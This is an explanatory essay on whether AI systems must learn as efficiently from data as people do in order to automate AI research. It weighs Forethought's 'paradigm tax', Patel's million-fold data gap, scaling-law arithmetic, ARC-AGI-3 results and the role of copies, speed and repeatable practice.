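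AIs like these would reach parity by relying heavily on what people have written and built. For example, a current model mastered the transformer by learning from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and codebases that use the idea in different settings, not from the paper that introduced it. Companies have also spent years turning real software into practice tasks that teach models today's ways of working.

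Then the AIs start to change the field. They might invent improvements as important as mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text, and later perhaps something as important as the transformer. They might also create better programming languages and new ways of organising research. Each change makes the human material less relevant to the AIs' work, and they may fall below human level at using their own inventions.

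An inventor can understand an invention badly. Forethought points out that we understand general relativity far better today than Einstein did in 1917. Suppose an AI tests thousands of network designs and finds one that trains with a third of the usual computing power. The AI knows that the design works, but it may not know which settings suit it, how it tends to fail, or which familiar tricks now do harm. Other people have already answered such questions about the transformer, but for the new design the AI has only its own experiments to learn from.

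The company could keep the old design. Forethought expects companies to adopt a new technique only when the benefit justifies learning it. But skipping a promising technique also slows progress.

### Why can't the AI write its own textbook?

An AI that discovers a technique can describe it, and its developer can add the description to the next model's training data. Forethought considers this possibility but argues that a handful of papers would teach an inefficient learner very little. To learn the technique properly, the next model would need a broad and varied collection of texts and programs that use it, and the AIs would have to produce that collection themselves. AI research doesn't require this extra work today. Text written by AIs is also often less effective for training than text written by people. With current methods, training on AI-written data alone often gives worse results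 than training on a mixture that includes some human writing.

Forethought accepts that the objection succeeds once AI training is about as sample-efficient as human learning, though it expects AI to reach that efficiency only late in a software intelligence explosion. This connects the paradigm tax to Greenblatt's claim. The researchers who took up the transformer in 2017 learned from a paper, some code and their own experiments, since they didn't have millions of tutorials either. The paradigm tax would be very small for a system that learned as they did.

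*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* describes a thought experiment in which a language model is trained only on text from before linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices that neural networks depend on. The model would have to build up the whole subject in its context window, but the post argues that real understanding has to be in the weights. This is an intuition, but a developer could test it by filtering everything related to linear algebra out of a model's training data.

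Reed similarly asks how good AIs would be at coding if the internet had never existed. He guesses that getting them to today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He uses the example to describe most work outside coding, but an AI working with a brand-new technique would face a milder version of the same shortage of examples.

### Ways of paying the tax

A company could have its AIs write the missing teaching material, perhaps millions of worked examples that each apply the new technique to a different problem. Machine learning suits this approach fairly well, because the AIs can run the code and discard examples that fail. But generating the examples would use computing power that could otherwise go to experiments, and good material is hard to make. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for several leading AI developers,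 told Transformer that a shortage of human experts severely limits the work of building them. A technique that only AIs have used would have no human experts.

Another option is to improve how AIs learn in context. An AI could work with a manual for the technique and a full record of past experiments in its context. Today's models learn this way less flexibly than people do, and over shorter periods. Forethought thinks large gains would probably require a model whose context consists of its own internal "thoughts" instead of words, so that it can build up new concepts as it works.

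Or developers could improve training itself, so that a model gains lasting skill from a small amount of new material. This would bring it closer to continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience at work. But *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) notes that a model trained on one set of expert demonstrations after another can generalise poorly and forget much of what it knew. The paper proposes self-distillation, in which the model acts as its own teacher. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has said there is some evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, though their company would benefit greatly if they were right.

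Teaching material written by AIs would leave the models as inefficient at learning as before. Improving in-context learning or training would make them more efficient, so a company that dealt with the inefficiency in either of these ways would be building the kind of system Greenblatt expects.

### Would the tax stop progress?

Forethought concludes that the tax would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating. In one of its examples, AIs would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a bottleneck makes each step take 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second still takes only a month and a half. To cancel the acceleration in this example, the bottleneck would have to slow the second step by a factor more than four times as large as the factor for the first.

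Forethought considers a second problem, that training data becomes harder to improve once it is better than anything human experts can produce. It thinks the two problems together are unlikely to more than double the time the explosion takes.

This is an informed guess, and nobody has measured the tax. It assumes that each new paradigm is about as hard to master as the last. The tax could grow, because an AI that only half understands one method might write poor training material for the next. It could also shrink. People have to learn new techniques too, and they have little experience with a method that was just invented. Forethought expects AIs eventually to become much better than people at learning new techniques, because they can read everything about a technique and practise it in thousands of copies at once. Reed is more pessimistic. He told Transformer that even a very good automated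 researcher would probably be weaker at devising new paradigms, and he thinks many small delays could lengthen the process by several years.

Another objection Forethought raises to its own view is that some parts of AI research provide very little data, so AIs might have to match human sample efficiency before they could automate all of it. Forethought answers that at parity, people would still do those parts. If no people were available, it argues, the AIs could do them by checking constantly and thinking a great deal, which would slow them down badly but not enough to cancel their advantages elsewhere.

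That answer works if the AI only has to match human researchers, but a superhuman AI researcher has to meet a higher standard. Greenblatt interprets that standard to mean that adding human researchers to the system should barely help. If people were still better at the parts of research with little data, and those parts were slowing the AIs down, adding people would help a lot.

A reader who commented on the article thought there was a good chance that progress on fixed hardware couldn't keep accelerating until AIs learned about as efficiently as people, because their research taste would have to keep up with a changing field. The reader acknowledged that the AIs' other strengths might bring parity much sooner.

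The paradigm tax therefore gives little reason to think that AIs must learn efficiently to catch up with human researchers, but much more reason to think they must do so to stay ahead through several changes of method. Even then, enough AI-written teaching material might substitute for efficient learning.

### How many examples are there of something new?

All these arguments compare learners by how much data they need, a framing that Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks is often misleading. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argued that AI will eventually move to a new paradigm built on a fairly simple core of intelligence that nobody has discovered yet, and he cited the human brain as evidence that this is possible. In the discussion of the post, he noted that people often do things that have never been done before, and asked what sample efficiency could mean when there are zero samples.

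His example was running a restaurant. He said that forecasters who have language models in mind tend to imagine a development project that trains a model on emails and files collected from many successful restaurant owners, or one that builds a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. No human owner has learned the trade that way. Such a project may be slow or expensive, or impossible if the records don't exist.

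Another commenter agreed that the difference was real but didn't expect it to affect the speed of AI progress much. We can still roughly compare how much an AI and a person learn from the same data, including experience on the job. The comparison isn't meaningful where people succeed without learning, and the commenter admitted that the line between learning and other mental abilities is fuzzy. The commenter also thought that people would benefit from making their own training material for hard tasks, especially if one person could learn a skill and everyone else could copy it.

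This reply answers much of the objection, because "zero samples" describes only the first attempt. The first people to train a transformer had never seen a trained one, but they knew a lot about other networks, and after one run they had an example to learn from. From then on, it mattered how much they could learn from each result.

The first attempt requires a different ability. *You can't skip exploration* notes that people use "sample efficiency" both for drawing accurate conclusions from few observations and for choosing actions that produce informative ones. Suppose two engineers are looking for a fault with 64 equally likely causes. One finds tests that each rule out half of the remaining causes, so she needs six. The other checks the causes one at a time and needs about 32 tests on average. The second engineer needs about five times as much data, even though both may learn everything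 they can from each result.

Counting examples can't tell us why the first engineer did so much better. She planned her tests well, and planning falls under the other half of Greenblatt's claim, which is about fundamental cognitive tasks.

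## How far behind people are current models at learning from little data?

Most comparisons between human and machine learning are based on how much data each uses, even though that is weak evidence of how well a learner picks its next experiment. One much-discussed figure, from Patel's June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, is that language models need about a million times as much text as a person.

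### Two hundred million words

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, someone who is awake 15 hours a day has taken in about 200 million words by age 18, over about 100,000 waking hours. Companies train their best models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's 200 million words, 100 trillion is 500,000 times, and it takes 200 trillion to reach a million times.

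Known figures for open models fall in the lower part of this range. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, lists DeepSeek-V3 at 14.8 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout at 40 trillion. These counts are 74,000 and 200,000 times a person's 200 million words.

These ratios compare how much text people and models take in, not how much they need to reach the same skill. Part of the difference arises because a model's training text covers thousands of subjects that most people never study, such as Portuguese tax law and organic chemistry. A person who wanted to learn all of them would also have to read far more than 200 million words.

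But breadth doesn't explain why models still need so much practice at single skills after reading all that text. Patel points to job listings from companies that sell training data. These companies hire specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files or to write realistic securities filings, and he estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. One common training method has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice.

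### Evolution and the senses

Some people object that the comparison ignores evolution, which shaped the human brain, while a model starts training from random numbers. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of anything like a model's training. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes and a frontier model at terabytes. The genome holds even less information than that, because 3 billion base pairs at two bits each come to 0.75 gigabytes. Patel thinks evolution is more likely to have found good settings for the learning process and good goals for it to pursue, while the connections between neurons form during a person's life.

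The LessWrong post agrees that "evolution" is not an explanation until someone identifies what the genome contributes. Curiosity is one candidate. Some Atari games give out points so rarely that a program pressing buttons at random learns almost nothing. Agent57, a program that also earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in a well-known collection. The post predicts that other human drives will be harder to copy because they took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

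Greenblatt's claim doesn't depend much on where human efficiency came from. Evolution may explain the gap, but it doesn't make the gap smaller, because an AI has to compete with researchers who already have everything evolution gave them.

Counting what people see could make the gap much smaller. Patel estimates that a person's sensory experience up to adulthood amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. In his later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he says an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. At that rate, 100,000 waking hours would take up 100 billion tokens, which is in the same range. That is still 100 times less than 10 trillion tokens and 1,000 times less than 100 trillion.

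The LessWrong post counts bits instead and estimates that a 12-year-old has received about 15 times as much information as the model. It puts the rate at which the eyes send information to the brain at about 12 million bits a second, which adds up to 2.4 × 10^15 bits over the 200 million seconds that a child spends awake before turning 12. Forty trillion tokens of text, at four bits each, contain about 1.6 × 10^14 bits.

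The two estimates disagree because much of what we see is repetitive. By the second method, a child who stares at a wall for an hour receives over 40 billion bits, but learns almost nothing from them. According to the post itself, its estimate doesn't remove this kind of repetition.

Patel and Byrnes both answer the sensory objection by pointing to people who lack a sense. In a comment under the post, Byrnes recalled that vision supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, yet people born blind are about as capable as sighted people, except at tasks that require sight. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by reading and signing take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is good evidence that human intelligence doesn't come from the amount of visual data people receive. It doesn't settle whether people learn something from touch, movement and the company of others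 that they couldn't learn from text, because blind people have those experiences too.

### Learning to drive

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel claims that even counting the 16 years of life before that, the teenager has used at least three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla needed for their self-driving cars.

We can check this with distances from the LessWrong post. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 93,000 hours. Tesla's total is about 3,600 times that, as Patel says, but Waymo's is only about 70 times. Waymo's total is more than 300,000 times the teenager's 20 hours of practice.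 These ratios are rough, because Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles and neither company necessarily learns from every mile its cars drive, but counting the teenager's earlier life still lowers them by a factor of thousands.

According to the post, most of the shocking comparisons are flawed because they set a person with years of relevant experience against a network that has none. In a 2018 experiment that the post cites, Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise its objects. They replaced meaningful objects with plain blocks, for instance, and filled the background with textures that hid which surfaces a player could stand on. Hiding all the main visual clues about objects raised the time people needed to finish from under two minutes to over 20. A learning program tested on a smaller, related game was mostly unaffected, because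 it had no prior knowledge of what ladders and spikes usually do.

Byrnes agreed that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving lessons with all of Waymo's data, and proposed a fairer test. Suppose a developer gives a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by 30 hours in a real car. Byrnes says that no existing program could then drive as well as a person. If one could, somebody would have used it, since training it this way would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

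The post's author guessed in reply, with 60% confidence, that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. This version would need over a thousand times as much memory as the computer in a current Tesla. Even under this hopeful guess, the program would learn from about two years of driving, while a teenager needs a few dozen hours.

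The post also lists ways to get more out of the same data, which companies had little reason to try while text on the internet was plentiful. Training on the same text four times improves a model almost as much as training once on four times as much text. Developers can also train a model to write new documents related to those in its training set, then add them to the set. Adding these documents produced up to about 60% of the improvement in answering questions that 20 times as much original text would have produced. In another experiment, a model first trained on patterns from simple grid simulations, which contain no words, then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

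These savings are useful but small next to a factor of 100,000. The post's other explanations are the size of the brain and people's ability to mentally rehearse events. It doesn't estimate how much each explanation contributes, so its conclusion that most of the gap disappears on inspection is a judgement. It also predicts that most further savings will require extra computing power. One commenter suggested another cause, that people mostly learn from their own attempts and can look for the information they lack, while a model in its first stage of training reads whatever its developer has collected.

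### Would a much larger model need less data?

The human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. The LessWrong post compares this with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Claude Mythos, one of the largest language models. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain would be about 15 times as large. Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, so size might explain part of the gap.

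A formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, in a paper known as Chinchilla, lets us calculate how large that part is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, and A and B are constants. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents were a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

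The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. A company with a fixed budget can therefore make the model 1% larger if it uses 1% less data. The larger model reduces the size term by about 0.34%, and the smaller data set increases the data term by about 0.28%. At the best division of the budget, these two changes cancel out, so

0.34 × (size term) = 0.28 × (data term).

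The size term is then 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term, and the two together are 1.82 times the data term.

If the model were infinitely large, the size term would vanish, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its former value without raising the total loss. Because the data term is proportional to 1/D^0.28, where D is the amount of data, D could shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10. A model only 15 times larger would need about a quarter of the data. Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to, but under this formula even an unlimited number would reduce the data needed by less than a factor of ten.

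The result depends on the starting point. Companies often train a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. If such a model's size term were three times its data term, unlimited size would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 140. That is a much larger reduction, but still far below 100,000.

Other exponents don't help much either. If both exponents were one third, the factor would be 8. For the factor to reach 100,000, both exponents would have to be about 0.06, and doubling the data would then reduce the data term by only 4%.

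Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The calculation supports him on model size, since enlarging this kind of model wouldn't by itself close a gap of 100,000. It doesn't show how much data a different learning algorithm would need, because that algorithm would have its own constants and perhaps its own formula. The formula also holds constant the model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts text. People are poor at predicting text, and the LessWrong post notes that language models were already better at it in 2022. A person who understands a book may be much worse than a model at guessing its next word, so equal loss is a doubtful standard for comparing the two.

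Those who expect a better algorithm disagree about what it will look like. Byrnes concedes that the view of the brain as a gigantic language model is coherent, but he thinks it is wrong, partly because the brain's circuits look nothing like a transformer's. The post predicts that the missing pieces will resemble methods researchers already use.

### Learning within a session

All the figures for language models so far concern learning in the weights. The post *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* accepts Patel's figure but objects that it measures "the wrong loop". Training happens before the model is deployed, and a company can spread its cost over billions of sessions. On this view, the relevant measure for an AI that does research is how quickly it learns from what it encounters during that work.

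The gap looks much smaller when models learn in context. According to the LessWrong post, a good language model will often pick up a new notation from a single example. It can use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading the documentation once, and it adopts a codebase's conventions within a session.

A model can learn a new notation from a few examples because it has already been trained on thousands of others, so it only has to infer which part each symbol plays. Similarly, a child who knows horses can learn the word "zebra" from one picture. Learning in context is thus efficient partly because of the inefficient training that came before, and we should expect it to weaken as the new material becomes less like anything in the training data.

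Models also keep far more detail in context than in their weights. Patel's essay on learning on the job compares the two for Llama 3 70B, an older open model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for only 0.075 bits per token of training text. For each token it reads in context, the model stores 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, about 35 million times as much. This lets it look back at the exact wording of a manual, whereas it retains very little of most documents in its training data.

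However, these figures measure storage space, not learning. If a token of text contains about four bits of information, as the LessWrong post assumes, nearly all of the 320 kilobytes must be the model's own elaboration of the text. So the figures don't show that the model learns 35 million times as much from a token in context.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success, can add even less information to the weights per token. If the only feedback is whether the final answer was right, each attempt gives the model at most one bit. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calculates that training on the longest chains of reasoning yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens.

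Storing this much detail in context soon takes a lot of memory. At 320 kilobytes per token, a context of about 430,000 tokens takes as much memory as all of Llama 3 70B. Patel mentions the common view that a new employee needs six months or more to become productive, and asks whether a model could keep those six months in its context. At 2,000 words an hour and eight hours a day, six months of work would be about two million tokens, or 640 gigabytes. An AI researcher that reads code and experiment logs would process many more tokens.

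Newer designs store less per token, and Patel doubts that memory is the main obstacle. A bigger obstacle may be that models tend to do worse with very long contexts. Amodei suggested to Patel that this may happen because companies train models on shorter contexts than they offer to users.

### A test in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests learning within a session, in situations a model hasn't seen before. It consists of 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to experiment to learn what each action does and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

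The score depends on how many actions the AI needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, its score for the level is (*h*/*a*)². An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Beating the baseline adds a little to the score, which can offset weaker levels in the same game. Later levels count for more than early ones. Computing power spent between moves doesn't affect the score, so the test measures how much experience of a game the AI needs.

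The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. The forum user momom2 called the contrast between people's 100% and the models' scores "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose a measure that guaranteed the result. The criticism is partly fair, since a typical person would not have scored 100%. But the claim at issue is about matching the best human researchers, so people who can finish the games are a reasonable standard.

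When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. By then, OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about how to run the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a score three times as high when the model kept its reasoning and summarised the older parts of its context.

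The same issue explains GPT-6 Astra's two scores in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. With OpenAI's own tools for keeping reasoning and summarising long sessions, Astra scored 99.9%. In a run with these tools, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with these tools when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

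The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies' models. The higher score is more relevant to Greenblatt's claim, because a company using AI to do research would be unlikely to delete the model's reasoning after every step. Even the 62.7% score is more than a hundred times the best score from six months earlier.

Scores have since risen a little further. ARC Prize lists 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on 17 November, which TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) describes as the first perfect score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%. These scores probably also come from setups that used the companies' own tools, as GPT-6's 99.95% in the same table appears to.

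Many other recent models do very badly. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55% in November even though it got 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older test in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of pictures. If the difference isn't due to the setup, it suggests that a model can be good at drawing conclusions from examples it is given but poor at finding examples itself.

The best models now learn these games from no more experience than capable people need. It is less clear how they gained this ability. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that companies' models had been trained, intentionally or not, on large numbers of puzzles resembling its two earlier tests. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the tests' numbering of colours although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The foundation made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the 25 public ones to make such training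 less useful. But a developer could still generate huge numbers of small exploration games for training. A model trained this way would learn new games of this kind from little experience, but only after a very large amount of training on similar ones.

The games are also much simpler than research. Their rules never change, and each has a definite end. A person can finish each game in about 20 minutes, while a new researcher keeps learning about her company's systems for months. ARC Prize says the test lacks the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

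### Keeping what a session taught

A model can leave notes for its next session, but Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by having each student try it once, write down what went wrong, and hand the notes to another student who has never played.

Continual learning would require changing the model's weights, which is an inefficient way to learn from data. The model that predicts a programmer's next edit in the code editor Cursor does keep learning from use, but it uses more than 400 million requests a day to learn one thing, which is what suggestions users accept. Patel knows of no model that learns different things for different users in this way. A single session may give a person plenty to learn from, but it contains far too little data for this kind of training.

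A developer also has to decide what the model should learn from a session. Most of the transcript doesn't matter, and training the model to predict all of it would mean changing the weights to store it, which could damage skills the model already has.

Self-distillation avoids some of this. The teacher is the model with the full session in its context, and the student is the same model without it. The student attempts a task, and at each token the training moves its predictions closer to the teacher's. Suppose Tuesday's session showed that a certain test gives false results when the machines are busy. When the test fails, the teacher predicts that the next step is to run it again, and the student gradually learns to predict this too, without Tuesday's session in its context.

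The method needs no automatic check of the final answer, and it gives feedback at every token instead of a single right or wrong at the end. It works less well when the student makes a mistake early in a task, because everything afterwards builds on that mistake. One proposed fix is for the teacher to rewrite the attempt from that point on. More fundamentally, the student can learn only what the teacher worked out in context, so if the teacher misunderstood why the test failed, training will make that misunderstanding permanent.

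Patel imagines that by the end of 2027, an AI might work alongside someone for a week and then receive a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, training would transfer what the AI had learned into its weights. But a week of research involves hundreds of decisions, and a single rating doesn't show which of them were good.

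## Can speed, copies and cheap practice replace efficient learning?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel points out that nobody would pay to train a programmer who had to read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming competent, but a company can profit from training an AI this wastefully. A person has one working life and handles one project at a time, while a model can be trained on all that code once and then used in billions of sessions.

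The main argument against requiring efficient learning of an AI researcher is that speed, copies and extra practice could make up for slow learning. Greenblatt allowed for this when he wrote that the AI's learning need only be competitive with human learning once its structural advantages are counted. In the summary of his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel wrote that AIs' collective advantages "have nothing to do with raw IQ". Each advantage helps a slow learner in a different way, and some help less with research than with ordinary office work.

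### How the structural advantages work

Copies of an AI can practice in parallel. If a company wants to know which of 1,000 settings trains a small model best, 1,000 copies can each try one. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the AI workforces of leading companies will grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. But what each copy learns stays in its own session until someone passes it on as text or trains it into the weights. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so agreement among a thousand of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people.

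Thinking speed gives the AI more time to consider each result. At 30 times human speed, an AI does a year's worth of thinking in about 12 days. It can't make a 60-day training run finish sooner, but during that run it has about five years of thinking time to reread logs, compare explanations and write down predictions. A slow learner can partly compensate this way, but it can't recover information that the run didn't measure by thinking longer.

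An AI with wide knowledge needs fewer examples because it starts closer to the answer. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AIs are best at, where persistence and ideas from neighbouring fields help a great deal. His example is the transformer. Before its inventors published it in 2017, many researchers had already identified attention, which lets a model draw on any earlier part of a text, as a way to train in parallel and carry information over long passages. Patel reports Sholto Douglas's view that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Perhaps an AI that had read everything would have done so, although the right combination of ideas is easier to see afterwards. Wide knowledge helps least with techniques that no human writing covers.

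A company can train one AI and copy it instead of training each worker separately. The copies also keep skills that nobody can explain. In *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, Timothy B. Lee describes giving ChatGPT nine paragraphs of his own unpublished essay. It correctly named him as the author but couldn't give a specific reason. A human editor with that instinct would struggle to teach it to an apprentice, but a company can pass it on by copying the model.

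However, the copies have only the intuitions that training produced. Lee argues that human scientists keep forming new intuitions as they run experiments, while a model with fixed weights has no reliable way to do so during a session. If he is right, the copies won't reliably gain new intuitions until the company trains the model again.

Efficient learning matters most when the task keeps changing. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* uses the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat professional StarCraft II players in short matches. The essay predicts that a human would win a best-of-100 match played over a month by learning the program's weaknesses, because AlphaStar doesn't learn between games and, if it did, would learn more than 2,500 times more slowly than a person. But DeepMind could spend the month training AlphaStar on a huge number of new games against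 itself. Slow learning would decide the match only if that practice didn't prepare AlphaStar for the human's new tactics. AI research has no opponent looking for weaknesses to exploit, but the field does change while researchers work in it.

The remaining advantage, spreading the cost of training over many uses, is weaker in research. Suppose it costs $10 million to teach a model a skill. If customers use the skill in ten million sessions, the training costs $1 per session. If only the company's own AI researchers use it, in a thousand sessions, the training costs $10,000 per session. The company may still pay, since one better training method could save it far more than $10 million, but it can't train as wastefully as it could for a skill that millions of customers want.

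### Why parity might come before efficient learning

Forethought argues that AIs will probably reach parity with human researchers while they are still worse than people at learning. It defines parity as the point when a company's AIs, working alone, could make a year's worth of research progress, at the pace of 2020–25, as fast as its human researchers could without any AI developed after 2020. The definition specifies an amount of progress because AIs might start quickly and then get stuck.

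The argument relies on parity meaning that AI's total research output equals people's. An AI that matched people at every part of research, and was also faster and more numerous, would already be well past parity. So at parity, it must be worse than people at something. Forethought expects it to be worse at learning from little data and at the closely related skill of applying lessons to new situations.

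This is a good reason to expect some weakness at parity, but we can't infer from it how large the weakness will be. The AI might need twice as many examples as a person, or 10,000 times as many.

Forethought responded to the objection that some parts of AI research have very little data by saying that AIs could get through those parts slowly. As a rough calculation, if these parts take up 10% of human researchers' time and AIs do everything else 30 times as fast as people, the AIs would finish the other 90% of the work in 3% of the researchers' total time. They could then spend the remaining 97% on the low-data parts, almost ten times as long as people spend on them, and still finish at the same time as the people.

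A superhuman AI researcher can't be as slow at the low-data parts of the job, because it must do the whole job 30 times as fast as the best human. Even if it did the other 90% of the work instantly, it would have to do the low-data 10% three times as fast as people. A weakness at low-data work could therefore keep an AI from reaching this level, even if it hardly mattered for matching human researchers.

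AIs that learn poorly could still speed up research a great deal with people's help. Forethought guesses that at parity, AIs and people together might contribute ten times as much as people alone, since people could leave execution to the AIs and concentrate on plans and priorities. If labour and computing power each account for about half of research progress, as Forethought assumes, software progress would be about three times as fast (√10), and AI progress as a whole about twice as fast.

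Forethought is less confident that companies will reach parity quickly. There is plenty of data on coding but much less that shows good research taste. If skills from practice tasks don't transfer well, a company may have to create separate practice material for most parts of AI research, for example by recording its researchers' screens. Forethought thinks this could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

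### When copies can make up for slow learning

Copying a trained model can make up for inefficient learning only if enough people would otherwise have to learn the same skill. Suppose a person needs 10 examples to learn a skill and a model needs 10,000, a thousand times as many. If a company has 500 researchers who each have to learn the skill, they use 5,000 examples in total. The company can train the model once and copy it, so the model needs only twice as many examples as the researchers. With more than 1,000 researchers, the model would need fewer.

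Now suppose only four examples occur each year. The person, who needs ten, would have to wait two and a half years, while the model would have to wait 2,500 years for the 10,000 it needs. Running more copies wouldn't help, because they can't make the examples arrive sooner. The model's ability to learn once for all its copies no longer saves anything either, because the 500 people can all learn from the same ten events.

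A learner that needs *n* examples and gets *r* of them a year takes *n*/*r* years. Copies can replace efficient learning where a company can make the examples inside a data centre, because each copy can produce its own and so raise *r*. They can't replace it where they all have to wait for the same event, because *r* stays the same.

Some examples are rare in any one place but common overall. If a thousand firms each produce four a year and share them, the model gets 4,000 a year and catches up with the person. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in the same job recording their screens and wearing cameras, which would give an AI about 300 years of experience in four months. AI companies can't easily pool examples from their largest training runs, because only a few companies do such runs and they compete with each other.

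### Checking the answer isn't enough

A verifiable task, one whose success a computer can check easily and reliably, seems well suited to practice. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel adds that the company training the AI must be able to repeat the task many times from the same starting point, which he calls "grindability".

Repetition matters because it shows which actions led to success. To train a model at coding, a company can take a software project with one feature missing and have a thousand agents each try to add it to an identical copy. Because the copies are identical, whether an agent succeeds depends only on its actions and on chance, and chance averages out over enough attempts. Training then makes the successful actions more likely.

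Patel's example is computer use, meaning operating websites and programs through the screen as a person does. Success is usually easy to check, for instance by seeing whether the right item was ordered. Yet he observed that AIs were improving much more slowly at computer use than at coding and mathematics. A thousand agents can't practise the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. Companies can build imitations of Gmail or Slack for practice, but this takes a lot of work.

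Computer use is an imperfect test of the idea, since Patel also mentions that models see little good visual data early in training and that video quickly fills their context. He expects rapid progress once AIs can build accurate imitations of these programs themselves. If so, the obstacle is the work of building the imitations, which better coding can remove. Better coding can't do the same for court cases or elections, which take months or years and can't be rerun with one speech changed to see whether it made the difference.

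### Which AI research is repeatable?

Parts of AI research suit this kind of practice extremely well. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Recursive, an AI developer, claims in conference material from AI Engineer (2026) that its automated system lowered the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. At that speed, 10,000 runs take about nine days on one set of hardware and just over two hours on a hundred sets. A learner that needs 10,000 examples is therefore at almost no disadvantage here compared with a person who needs ten.

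Practice on other small training setups takes nearly as few resources. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that Karpathy, an AI researcher, spent months adjusting the training of a small model by hand, then let an AI agent work on it overnight. The agent found adjustments he had missed, including some that affect one another. Karpathy concludes that where an objective measure exists, people should stop supervising every step, but he doesn't expect the gains to carry over smoothly to "softer" work.

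Larger experiments can still be repeated, but each one costs more. If an experiment occupies 100 machines for a day, running it 10,000 times takes a million machine-days, or ten days on 100,000 machines. A company might pay that for a very valuable skill, but not for every new skill. Full-scale experiments are too expensive to repeat that many times, and a research programme lasting several years is almost as hard to repeat as an election.

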